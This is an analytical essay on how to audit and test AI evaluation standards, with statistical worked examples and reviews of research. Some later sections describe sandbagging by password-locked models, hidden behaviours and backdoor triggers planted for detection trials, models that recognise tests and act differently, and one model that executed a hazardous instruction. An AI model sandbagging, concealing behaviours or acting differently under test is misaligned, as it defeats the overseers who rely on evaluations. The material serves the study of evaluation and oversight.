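Employers whose reports are missing haven't necessarily broken the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same tool and correctly reach different answers about whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how much weight either gives it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning the public can't tell whether an employer has complied.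 Of 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The published impact ratios are poor evidence that the law has made hiring fairer, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it. Publishing it could invite a discrimination claim. Only nine of the 386 published ratios are below 0.8, but in a companion study, people who worked in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

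### When is a requirement verifiable?

ISO/IEC tell committees to include only requirements that someone can verify, and their separate guidance on conformity assessment gives more detail. In the 2009 edition of that guidance, they advised drafters to write requirements that all users will interpret the same way, to state them as outcomes, with limits and tolerances where relevant, and to include a method for checking them. If different parties assess conformity, their results should be comparable. The 2026 edition keeps comparability as one of its five principles.

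A requirement is therefore verifiable if an assessor can get the evidence, has a method for examining it, and knows the threshold for passing, and if another competent assessor would apply the same threshold. "Shall address precision" doesn't meet this test. A committee could instead require a laboratory to run each of at least 20 samples ten times and compare the results with a tolerance it had written down beforehand. The laboratory would still choose the tolerance, but an assessor could check whether it had kept to it.

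Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, likewise want criteria on which an auditor can form an unambiguous opinion. They have carried out audits under the New York law. The law's impact ratios largely meet this condition once the auditor has the data. But an outsider can't verify whether the law covers an employer's tool, because the company holds the evidence.

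SMARTIE, a British research project that ran from 1990 to 1995, tried to develop a way of assessing software standards by measurement. Fenton and Page (1993) reported on its first half in *Towards the evaluation of software engineering standards*. They treated a standard as a set of requirements and found that nobody could objectively assess conformance to most of them. In *Evaluating software engineering standards*, Pfleeger, Fenton and Page (1994) hoped that the project's procedure would eventually identify the standards most likely to improve software in a given setting.

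That hope depended on being able to tell who had followed a standard. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) found more than 250 software standards but no evidence that any of them was effective by their criteria. They were more concerned that the wording of standards generally made it impossible to find out. If assessors can't agree on which projects conformed, nobody can compare the results of those projects with the results of the others.

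A standard can be easy to verify and still miss its purpose. New York's median rule is easy to verify, but it gives a perfect score to a tool that puts only men in the top 20.

### Writing the weakest evaluation that complies

Jin and colleagues advise drafters to consider the least that someone could do to fulfil each requirement. An auditor can extend this advice to the whole standard:

1. List every requirement and write down the least demanding reading that a competent assessor could accept.
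2. Design the cheapest single evaluation that satisfies all these readings at once.
3. Ask whether this evaluation has the stated property, by reasoning or by carrying it out.
4. If it doesn't, change the requirement that let it through, then start again with the revised text.

For ASB 018, the permissive readings in Jin and colleagues' study provide much of the first step. A minimal study could look like this:

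| Requirement | What the minimal study does |
|---|---|
| Address accuracy | Checks one result for a one-person sample by hand |
| Address precision | Runs one sample twice |
| Evaluate inputs that vary from run to run | Changes one input and records what happens |
| Consider errors in the number of contributors | Reruns one mixture with one contributor too many and one too few |
| Perform sufficient studies of variability | Uses two samples that differ in one relevant way |
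| Evaluate sample types and numbers for the intended use | States that the samples were appropriate |

A handful of mixtures, including a degraded one, could cover most of the remaining testing requirements, but such a study could not establish the range of samples on which the software works. All five studies did more than this. New York's later study, for example, used 169 two-person and 40 five-person mixtures to test sensitivity and specificity. The extra testing comes from the laboratory's own diligence or from other guidance, and a court can't infer it from a statement that the laboratory complied with ASB 018.

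A defender of the standard could object that no real assessor would accept the minimal study. There is some evidence that laboratories don't always choose the easiest reading. In its entry in the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details*, the state's public safety laboratory in Austin reported only partial implementation of ASB 018 until May 2025, because it had not yet met provisions on documentation and conformance. The auditor therefore has to find out whether assessors would pass the minimal study.

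The same exercise works on the imaginary network-testing standard, which requires a hundred tasks and ten attempts at each. The weakest compliant evaluation uses a hundred near-copies of one task, gives the model no tools, and stops each attempt after a single reply. It may produce a precise score of zero. A committee might add that testers "shall provide suitable tools", but a tester could then argue that a text editor is suitable. A better fix would list the tools and require the laboratory to show, before testing, that a skilled person or a known capable model can complete some of the tasks with them.

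### Giving two auditors the same case

The committee can find out how people read the requirements by giving the same evaluation records to two auditors who work separately. Each auditor decides whether each requirement is met and gives a reason. The records should include the weakest case, some ordinary evaluations and some that ought to fail, because two auditors who approve everything will agree perfectly even if they can't tell good work from bad.

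New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 is an example. The city's enforcement department relies on complaints and received only two in two years. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on a company blog, the department also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. Auditors from the State Comptroller's office examined the same companies and found at least 17 problems.

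Those figures don't show how many companies had problems. Suppose that the 17 problems were at 17 different companies, including the one that the city found. The two reviews then agree on one company with a problem and 15 without, which is 16 of 32, or 50%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. The city flagged 1/32 of the companies and the state 17/32, so two unrelated reviews with those rates would agree on

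(1/32 × 17/32) + (31/32 × 15/32) = 47%

of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement here is (0.50 − 0.47)/(1 − 0.47), or about 0.06, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

A low kappa doesn't by itself show that the rules are unclear, since one reviewer may have done a poor job. In this case, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's office blamed the city, calling enforcement "ineffective" and citing inaccurate compliance reviews. The auditors' written reasons help distinguish unclear rules from poor reviewing. If one auditor overlooked a document, the committee may need better training or checklists. If both read the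 same document and disagreed about whether it was "sufficient", the committee should rewrite the requirement.

High agreement between auditors also needs careful interpretation. If two auditors agree on all of 20 randomly chosen cases, the 95% upper bound on their rate of disagreement is about 14%, by the same calculation as for 20 tasks without a success. They may also agree because they trained together and share an interpretation that isn't in the standard's text. And if both correctly approve the weakest case, their agreement shows that the standard allows it.

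### What a false pass refutes

Suppose the auditors approve an evaluation that lacks the stated property. If the committee claimed that every conforming evaluation has the property, this one case refutes the claim, even if it is atypical or nobody outside the audit would ever submit it.

The same case is much weaker evidence against a claim about frequency. Suppose the committee claims that at most 5% of conforming evaluations are misleading. Even if the true rate is exactly 5%, an auditor who examines 20 random ones has a 64% chance of finding at least one that is misleading. The chance of finding four or more is only 1.6%, so finding four would be strong evidence against the claim. An evaluation that the auditor designed to be weak can't be included in this count, because it wasn't randomly sampled. Its relevance depends on how often people will do something similar, and they have more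 reason to if a pass is valuable and the loophole saves money.

A committee might claim only that conformance makes the property more likely. This can be true despite a few false passes, as long as evaluations that have the property (good ones) are more likely to conform than those that lack it (bad ones). As with the passing models earlier, a pass multiplies the odds that an evaluation is bad by f/g, where f is a bad evaluation's chance of passing and g is a good one's. If nearly all evaluations pass, good and bad alike, f/g is close to 1 and a pass provides almost no information.

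ASB 018 may be close to that point if it is read permissively. All five reports could then pass, including three that laboratories finished before the standard existed. But the repository contained no study that failed the standard, so Jin and colleagues could not compare the quality of conforming and non-conforming work.

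## How could anyone tell whether a standard works in practice?

To show that a standard improves evaluations, someone has to compare work that followed it with similar work that didn't. Defenders of a standard more often point to the good record of the industry that uses it. Graydon and Holloway cite a researcher who credited standards-based approaches in aviation and other industries with having "lowered accident rates dramatically", but they find the argument unconvincing.

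### Why a good record proves little

Organisations that follow a standard may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how careful their developers are. Suppose 100 careful developers and 100 careless ones each release one product. Accidents happen with 1% of the careful developers' products and 5% of the careless developers', and the standard has no effect on either group. If 80 of the careful developers and 20 of the careless ones follow the standard, the accident rate is 1.8% among followers and 4.2% among everyone else, so the standard appears to cut accidents by more than half.

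For safety-critical software, nobody has measured even the correlation between following a standard and having fewer accidents, and an accurate measurement would be hard to make. The developers of large passenger aircraft aim to make certain accidents unlikely over the combined working life of all aircraft of a type, so a few years without such an accident are weak evidence that they succeeded. Companies may also have used several versions of a standard over those years. Graydon and Holloway also mention anecdotes about lenient assessors, which suggest that companies have done different amounts of work for the same certificate.

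A poor record is just as hard to interpret. Critics of the Common Criteria have complained that it seems to have little effect on measures such as the number of known vulnerabilities. But the products that companies submit for evaluation may be the ones that attackers study hardest, which would lead to more of their vulnerabilities being found.

Another problem is that failures in AI evaluation are hard to see. An aircraft crash is public, but an evaluator who misses a dangerous capability may never find out.

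### The standard as written and as applied

A researcher first has to decide what to study, and one option is the text of the standard. The text is the same for everyone, anyone who can afford a copy can read it, and one person can analyze it alone, as Graydon did with the Common Criteria. But people who apply the standard may not do what a reader of the text would expect, especially where the wording is vague or the standard deliberately leaves the method open.

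A study of the standard as applied looks at what happened in projects that used it. It can pick up every effect the standard has on the result, including ones nobody thought of, but it also picks up much that has nothing to do with the standard. Graydon and Holloway note, for example, that developers' office layout might affect how many defects they introduce. The records such a study needs mostly belong to private companies, which may worry that sharing them would let competitors copy them or lead to lawsuits.

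Graydon and Holloway add a third option, the "recipe", which is a particular combination of techniques for meeting a standard. For an AI evaluation, this might be a specific set of tasks, the software that runs them and the AI model that scores them. Findings about a recipe carry over to any standard that allows it, but they can miss the effects of certification itself. Developers may work more carefully if they know that an outside certifier will check their work, so the same recipe could give worse results without one.

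### Possible studies and what blocks them

The most direct approach is to measure the effect, for example by counting the safety-related defects found after release in software built to each of two standards. This doesn't require knowing how the standards work. However, serious events may be too rare to compare, and the industries that use the two standards may differ in ways that explain the result.

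A researcher can test each requirement separately and infer how well the whole standard works. This allows experiments that can establish cause, but few exist. Experts disagree even about the value of the demanding test-coverage rule for flight-critical software, and there is little public data to settle the matter. A technique may also work only in combination with others, so good results for individual requirements don't guarantee that the whole standard works.

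Testing a necessary condition is often easier than testing directly whether a standard works. If a standard can work only when assessors interpret its requirements the same way, a researcher can check whether they do. Participants in the 2014 workshop that Graydon and Holloway describe also proposed checking whether standards work better at their stricter levels, and whether assessors have the skills to judge the safety arguments they receive. A failed check reveals a problem, but a standard that passes every check may still not work, because it may depend on a condition that nobody thought to test.

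The remaining strategy is to see whether a standard solves a known problem. If programs have been missing their response deadlines and a new edition adds a requirement about deadlines, researchers can count missed deadlines before and after the change. But they may overlook new problems that the requirement causes.

Each of these strategies needs data, and Graydon and Holloway discuss three ways of getting it:

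- **Historical records** cover far more use than any test before release. They are often private, and they may not be comparable. One company may log every defect while another logs only those it finds after the first round of testing.
- **Surveys** collect expert judgement. They can show how differently assessors interpret a requirement, but an expert's opinion that a technique works is not evidence of how well it works. Those who reply may also be unrepresentative, and the wording of the questions can sway them.
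- **Experiments with people** can control for other influences. For example, researchers can plant defects in a program and count how many the reviewers find. Professionals are hard to recruit, students may not resemble them, and volunteers have time only for small examples.

Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted broker could collect companies' data and anonymise it for researchers. They also suggest that employers could let staff volunteer for experiments, much as they let staff review papers for journals.

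A historical study of AI evaluation would currently have little useful evidence. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. When grouped by model and measurement, 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. With records like these, a researcher often couldn't tell whether an evaluation had followed a standard, let alone whether it was right.

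### Lane's approach for AI standards

Lane's report for NIST borrows its method from the evaluation of social programmes. It begins with a theory of change, an account of how an intervention is supposed to produce its results. A standards organisation controls the inputs (such as experts' time and existing research), the activities (drafting and consultation) and the output (the published standard). These are supposed to lead to outcomes, chiefly that people adopt the standard, and finally to goals such as faster innovation and trustworthy AI systems. Evaluators should ideally collect data at every step, starting before the standard is published. Lane warns that counting inputs, activities and outputs is not enough to measure impact.

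The evaluator also has to estimate what would have happened without the standard. Suppose a group of hospitals adopts a standard for combining patient records, and its rate of wrongly matched records falls from 10% to 6% in a year. If the rate at similar hospitals without the standard falls from 10% to 8% over the same year, the standard accounts for only two of the four percentage points. Economists call this method difference in differences, and it works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Lane warns that organisations which help to develop standards may differ systematically from those that don't, which is the same problem as with the careful developers. The evaluator can also compare the standard with a different one, which is more useful to someone choosing between the two.

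Lane's worked example is also about combining records, which means deciding which entries in different files refer to the same person. People increasingly use AI for this because the number of comparisons grows so quickly. Two files of 100 rows each require 10,000 comparisons, and two files of a million rows each require a trillion. In the education version of the example, a data security standard might allow more state and local agencies to combine their records. Lane would count those agencies, then check whether better information about the earnings that different courses lead to becomes available, whether students and parents use it, and whether the workforce ends up better trained or better paid. At each step, more factors besides the standard affect the result, so a rise in wages would be very weak evidence that the standard had worked.

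Lane presents the report as a sketch meant to start a discussion, and acknowledges that nobody has applied the approach to AI standards or to standards generally. Many products use several standards at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one. A finding in one setting may not hold in another, and sometimes there will be too few cases or too many other influences to evaluate a standard at all. A standard's goals may also take years to achieve. In agricultural research, the most common wait for a return on investment was 11 to 20 years. Lane is less cautious in claiming that standards developed with the people who will use them "inevitably increase innovation and greater trust", since an evaluation is supposed to test whether that is true.

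Innovation and trust are also different from the technical property that an evaluation standard is meant to secure. If a standard made it easy to produce flattering test results, companies might release products faster and customers might trust them more. Lane refers to "justified trust", but to find out whether trust in a test result is justified, someone has to compare the result with a known right answer.

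### A trial with planted faults

Researchers can know the right answer if they create it themselves. A committee could test an AI evaluation standard as follows:

1. The organisers prepare a set of models. Some have a planted fault or hidden capability, and the rest are clean. The organisers confirm that each plant works.
2. They randomly assign half of the evaluation teams to follow the standard and half to use their usual methods. All teams get the same access and the same number of hours, including any time they spend reading the standard.
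3. Each team gives a verdict on each of its models without knowing how many have faults.
4. An assessor checks whether the teams assigned to the standard actually conformed to it.
5. The organisers compare how often the two groups detect the planted faults and how often they raise false alarms about clean models.

Random assignment prevents the more careful teams from choosing the standard and making it look good. The main comparison should also include teams that were told to follow the standard but failed to conform, because conforming may take skill and leaving those teams out would favour the standard. If the result is disappointing, the assessor's findings can help show whether the requirements were ineffective or the teams didn't follow them.

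The design also suits a standard that is supposed to produce an accurate estimate, like the imaginary one for testing whether a model can break into networks. The organisers could train a capable model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. They would measure its real success rate with the password, then see how close each team's estimate comes without it. The trial-use period that Knight recommends before a standard is published would be a good time to do this.

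### Experiments that come close

No published experiment appears to have compared teams that followed an AI evaluation standard with teams that didn't, but researchers have tried out most of the parts such an experiment would need.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do during an evaluation. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and another team of three or four people tried to identify those two. Each sandbagging model was password-locked and had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test when given its password. The three benign models could not score more than five points below the model they were made from, but they could have odd habits meant to cause false alarms, such as switching languages.

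The investigators had 160 person-hours and classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. A trial needs benign models to reveal such false positives, because a team that flagged every model would have a perfect detection rate.

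Taylor and colleagues had only one team of investigators, so they couldn't compare two ways of working. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared 13 sets of tools in *AuditBench*, using an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Another tool, which altered the target model's internal signals to encourage honesty, lowered it to 22.3%. A similar trial could compare two standards by giving the agent different instructions instead of different tools.

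AuditBench also illustrates the weakness of testing a standard's requirements one at a time. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not help the agent, which used them too little, couldn't separate the clues from the noise, or failed to turn the clues into the right hypothesis. The success rate is generous because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment could not measure the rate of false alarms.

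How the organisers plant a fault can affect the result more than how the teams look for it, so the same standard could look excellent or nearly useless depending on which models the organisers chose. The best tool in AuditBench succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents describing the planted behaviour. It helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared when those models were also given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

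A US intelligence research programme ran the largest trials of this kind, described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The programme's test teams built 19,264 models, about half with a hidden trigger that made them misbehave. Research teams submitted software to detect the triggers, and NIST ran it on models those teams had never seen. The software often raised false alarms by flagging a model's ordinary errors as planted ones.

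The programme scored detectors on a scale that generally runs from 0.5, for no ability to separate clean models from faulty ones, to 1.0, for perfect separation (*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, 2024). In one round with large language models, four teams scored perfectly on a test set of only 12 models. Researchers then tried the same detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker triggers made little difference, with a median drop of less than 0.05. Reese and colleagues' results suggest that a trial should include weak faults as well as obvious ones, because how well a detector finds one kind doesn't reliably predict how well it finds the other.

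### Several institutes testing the same model

Government institutes have also run joint evaluations. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe one involving bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. In the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two models on 119 hacking exercises from two benchmarks. The three testers agreed on common settings, including ten attempts at each exercise, then varied them one at a time.

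The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing a single tool had a significant effect, though the two main tools overlapped so much that a model could often use one in place of the other. Making output more random lowered the success rate of one model but not the other. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts at each exercise and then levelled off. A standards committee could use results like these to decide which settings to fix and which to leave open.

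The other part of the exercise tested whether AI agents behave safely when they encounter fraud or sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. Human annotators disagreed with one AI judge on 15% to 36% of outcomes and with another on 23% to 41%, and the AI judges were usually more lenient. But the annotators sometimes disagreed among themselves about whether a task was malicious, and each result came from a single run. Nobody had planted faults in the models, so neither the annotators nor the AI judges could be checked against a known answer.

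A joint exercise without planted faults is a good way to test a claim of comparability. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute announced that the same international network had completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The institute expects agreement on good practice to make evaluations more comparable. The network could test this by giving one model to 20 laboratories, asking a random half to follow the guidance, and checking whether their scores are closer together than the other half's.

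However, a standard could bring laboratories' scores closer together without making them more accurate. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several ways of scoring the same 2,160 runs by AI agents. An AI judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored a run twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's built-in scoring on only 56.2% of runs. If a standard required every laboratory to use that judge, their results would become more alike even if the judge was often wrong.

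### How many planted cases are enough?

Taylor and colleagues point out that they studied too few models and teams to estimate a detection rate, with only ten models, five of them from a practice game, and one team of investigators. How many models and teams a trial needs depends on the question it is meant to answer.

Suppose a committee claims that teams following its standard detect 90% of planted faults, and a critic thinks the true figure is 70%. If the cases are independent, 28 are enough to distinguish the two rates reasonably well. The claim passes the test if the teams detect at least 24 faults. They would do so 86% of the time if the true rate were 90%, but only 4.7% of the time if it were 70%.

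To show that the standard caused the improvement, the trial also has to measure the detection rate without it. Let p₁ be the rate without the standard and p₂ the rate with it. The usual approximation for the number of planted cases in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. With rates of 70% and 90%,

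n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.09) / 0.04 = 58.8

so each group needs 59 planted cases, or 118 altogether. A more cautious test would need about 70 in each group.

These cases are not independent if one team examines several of them, because a skilled team will tend to do well on all of its models. Suppose each team receives ten models, five of them with planted faults, and the correlation between a team's results on the faulty ones is 0.2. The design effect is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, which raises the requirement to about 106 cases, or 22 teams, in each group. The teams should also receive different planted faults. If all 44 teams examined the same five faulty models, the organisers would learn little about how the standard performs on others.

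Taylor and colleagues' investigators spent 240 hours on five models, or 48 hours each. At that rate, 44 teams with ten models each would need about 21,000 hours, roughly 12 years of work for one person. Few committees could put in that much time. AI agents make large trials much easier. The AuditBench comparison, for example, comes to 11,648 investigations (56 models × 13 sets of tools × 16 runs). A committee could use agents to compare drafts of a standard and save the human teams for the final version.

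Teams in such a trial want to find the faults, but a laboratory that depends on a developer for its income may prefer not to. The organisers could measure the effect of this incentive by paying some teams a bonus for every model they clear. If those teams conform to the standard but miss many more of the planted faults than the other teams do, the standard relies too much on evaluators wanting to find faults.

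## Why is the step from requirement to property harder for general-purpose AI?

Most of the methods described so far come from fields where people know what they are testing and what it is for. The software in an aircraft's flight controls has one job, and its developer can't change it after approval without going back to the certifier. A general-purpose AI model has no single job, its developer may change it a week after the test, and the model may behave differently because it is being tested. Each difference means that meeting an evaluation standard's requirements may not establish the property the standard states.

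### Ten assumptions behind a clean result

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. In the tests it describes, evaluators think of ways a model could cause harm, design "proxy tasks" to stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do the proxy tasks. If it can't, the developer concludes that the model is probably safe to release. That conclusion depends on three assumptions about the model.

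Developers also use tests of today's models to predict whether later ones will be dangerous. They look for precursor capabilities, which are supposed to appear before the dangerous ones. These predictions rely on seven additional assumptions.

| Assumption | Can anyone justify it, according to Barnett and Thiergart? |
|---|---|
| **Existing models** | |
| Evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm | Perhaps for misuse by people, but much harder for an AI acting on its own |
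| A model that fails the proxy tasks would fail the dangerous ones | Potentially for misuse, but unclear how for an AI acting on its own |
| Evaluators have brought out the model's full capabilities | Perhaps for misuse, but currently unclear how for an AI acting on its own |
| **Future models** | |
| Evaluators have considered every relevant way the next models could cause harm | Perhaps eventually for misuse, but not at present, and not feasible for an AI acting on its own |
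| The proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursor capabilities | As for existing models |
| Dangerous capabilities can't appear without the precursors | Not rigorously at present |
| Evaluators have brought out the precursor capabilities | As for existing models |
| The precursors appear early enough for someone to notice and stop | No |
| Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable | Possibly, especially if developers must report it honestly |
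| Forecasts based on the evaluations are accurate | Not yet, because no forecaster has a track record |

Barnett and Thiergart don't say how long any justification would last. They qualify several verdicts with "currently" or "at present", so a committee that adopted the list would have to add its own dates. The list does show why a long-lasting claim is harder to justify. A certificate for one fixed version of a model depends on the first three assumptions, but one that also covers models the developer hasn't trained yet depends on all ten.

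They want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and outside experts to review the justifications. In their view, development of high-risk systems should stop unless the assumptions very probably hold. They think nobody can yet justify some of the assumptions about AI acting on its own, so under this rule a developer that relied on evaluations to rule out that danger would have to stop now. An auditor of standards who doesn't accept the rule can still use the list of assumptions to see what the rationale for an evaluation standard has to cover.

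### Uses without a fixed boundary

The proof for the repaired web-server standard relied on drawing tasks at random from a fixed list. Nobody can write such a list for everything people will do with a general-purpose model. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) notes that new capabilities may appear when someone trains a model further, changes its prompts or connects it to other tools, or when many people use it. An aircraft certifier can specify ranges of temperature, pressure and speed, but no short list of measurements describes the situations in which people use a chatbot.

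The uses that are missing from the list can matter more than the ones on it. Suppose a test shows that a model causes harm in less than 1% of the listed uses, but 10% of actual use is of other kinds. The test places no limit on the rate of harm in that 10%, so the most anyone can conclude about the overall rate is that it is below

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

More tests from the same list can reduce only the first term.

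Few test designers even draw tasks at random from a space they have defined. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their tasks, and 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain.

A committee can narrow its claim to a named class of tasks, as the invented standard did, or to a product with restricted uses, such as a model that can only change hotel bookings. These narrower claims are easier to defend, but neither covers the underlying general-purpose model.

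### Tasks that stand in for other tasks

Even within a named class, evaluators usually want to learn something beyond the score. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) argues for judging validity separately for each claim, because the same score can support one claim and not another. A model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems can probably also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but it is a much bigger step to conclude that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

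Their framework separates a criterion, which someone can measure directly, from a construct, which is abstract. Accuracy on textbook questions is a criterion and mathematical reasoning is a construct. It also distinguishes five forms of validity:

- **Content:** the test covers the relevant cases.
- **Criterion:** the score predicts, or agrees with, an accepted measure.
- **Construct:** the test measures the intended quality and not something else.
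- **External:** the result holds in other settings.
- **Consequential:** the evaluator has considered the effects of using the test.

The claim determines which of these need the most evidence. For the imaginary network test, "the model solves 3% of tasks like these" is about a criterion that the test measures directly, so the auditor mainly checks whether the tasks cover the class and whether the result holds elsewhere. "Models that score low here also fail against company networks" is about a different criterion. Someone could check this claim by comparing several models' test scores with their results in authorised attacks on real networks. "The model has little hacking ability" is about a construct and needs the most support, including evidence that low scores don't come from something irrelevant, such as trouble with the required answer format.

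Test designers often don't do this work. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers presented evidence of construct validity and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. They give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on the exam wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

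The review covers papers from leading conferences up to 2024, so it may miss tests that companies developed privately. Pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, with a chance-corrected score of 0.524. Still, the review found so few real-world tasks that a committee can't assume an established benchmark has a validity argument.

If a test is meant to rule out danger, success at its proxy task must also be necessary for success at the dangerous task, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. For example, a model might fail a test that requires it to write its own attack program and still be dangerous, because a real attacker could supply one. An easy task that every attacker would have to complete is therefore better for this purpose than an impressive one that some could skip.

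*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) applies Salaudeen and colleagues' framework to 19 studies that tested for eight properties that might lead to people losing control of AI, including strategic deception and the ability to replicate without human help. Three raters judged each study's construct, content and external validity, and none achieved high external validity. Uuk and colleagues add that high external validity may be unachievable for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test would be irresponsible. In those cases, a committee could not responsibly require realistic testing.

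Their ratings also depend heavily on how strictly the rater scores. For situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge about itself, they judged the evidence "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring would have made this "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". Two competent auditors could disagree in the same way about whether tests meet a requirement that they "shall have adequate external validity".

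### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation is evaluators' effort to bring out a model's best performance. They can give the model better tools, more attempts or more computing power, or improve the scaffold, the software that feeds it information and carries out its commands. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) warns that published scores mix up what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR has found that elicitation makes much more difference than the model's version on some tasks.

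*More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures computing power in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. In a longer exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

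AISI also estimated the longest cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. For the most capable models, this length rose from roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. If a standard set the lower budget and stated that passing models couldn't do tasks longer than two hours, a laboratory could follow the standard and still pass a model that does 14-hour tasks for anyone who pays for more tokens.

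*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which covers up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, found that the value of a larger token budget depended on the benchmark. On a set of medical questions, for example, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. Letting a model submit further answers improved scores on all five benchmarks where this was studied. The paper also cautions that a time limit or a cap on the number of steps, rather than the model's ability, may cause scores to level off.

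A standard could require laboratories to test at several token budgets and report the score at each. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, readers know the model can do better. If it has levelled off, they have some reason to think more tokens alone won't help, though a different tool still might.

Time also limits elicitation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators who get three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build their own scaffolds or repeat failed tests.

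How much effort is enough depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify a claim about misuse if they have better access than attackers will, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. If the public has only monitored access, attackers will struggle to do better than the evaluators did. When the threat is a model acting on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo, so evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities.

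### Recognised tests and shortcuts

More effort may not help if the model behaves differently during tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Every model did much better than chance, and newer commercial models did better than their predecessors. This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result.

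Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling robots, found that some models' written reasoning suggested such suspicion. Open-weight models were less often unsafe when they appeared to suspect a test, but overall the suspicion didn't appear to affect outcomes systematically. In one case, a model noted that refusing might be the "correct" response to the test, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

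Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, show how to adjust a claim for this possibility. They define the evaluation differential as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is the rate of some behaviour in test-like settings and P_D is the rate in settings like real use. Suppose a model deceives people in 5% of tests, and the safety claim is that it does so in at most 10% of real use. If other evidence suggests that the rate is 20 percentage points higher in real use, ED is −20 points and P_D is 25%. The model meets the limit in the test and breaks it in use. A committee can also use the formula to work out how much its claim can tolerate. Here, the rate in use can be up to five points higher than in the test before the claim fails.

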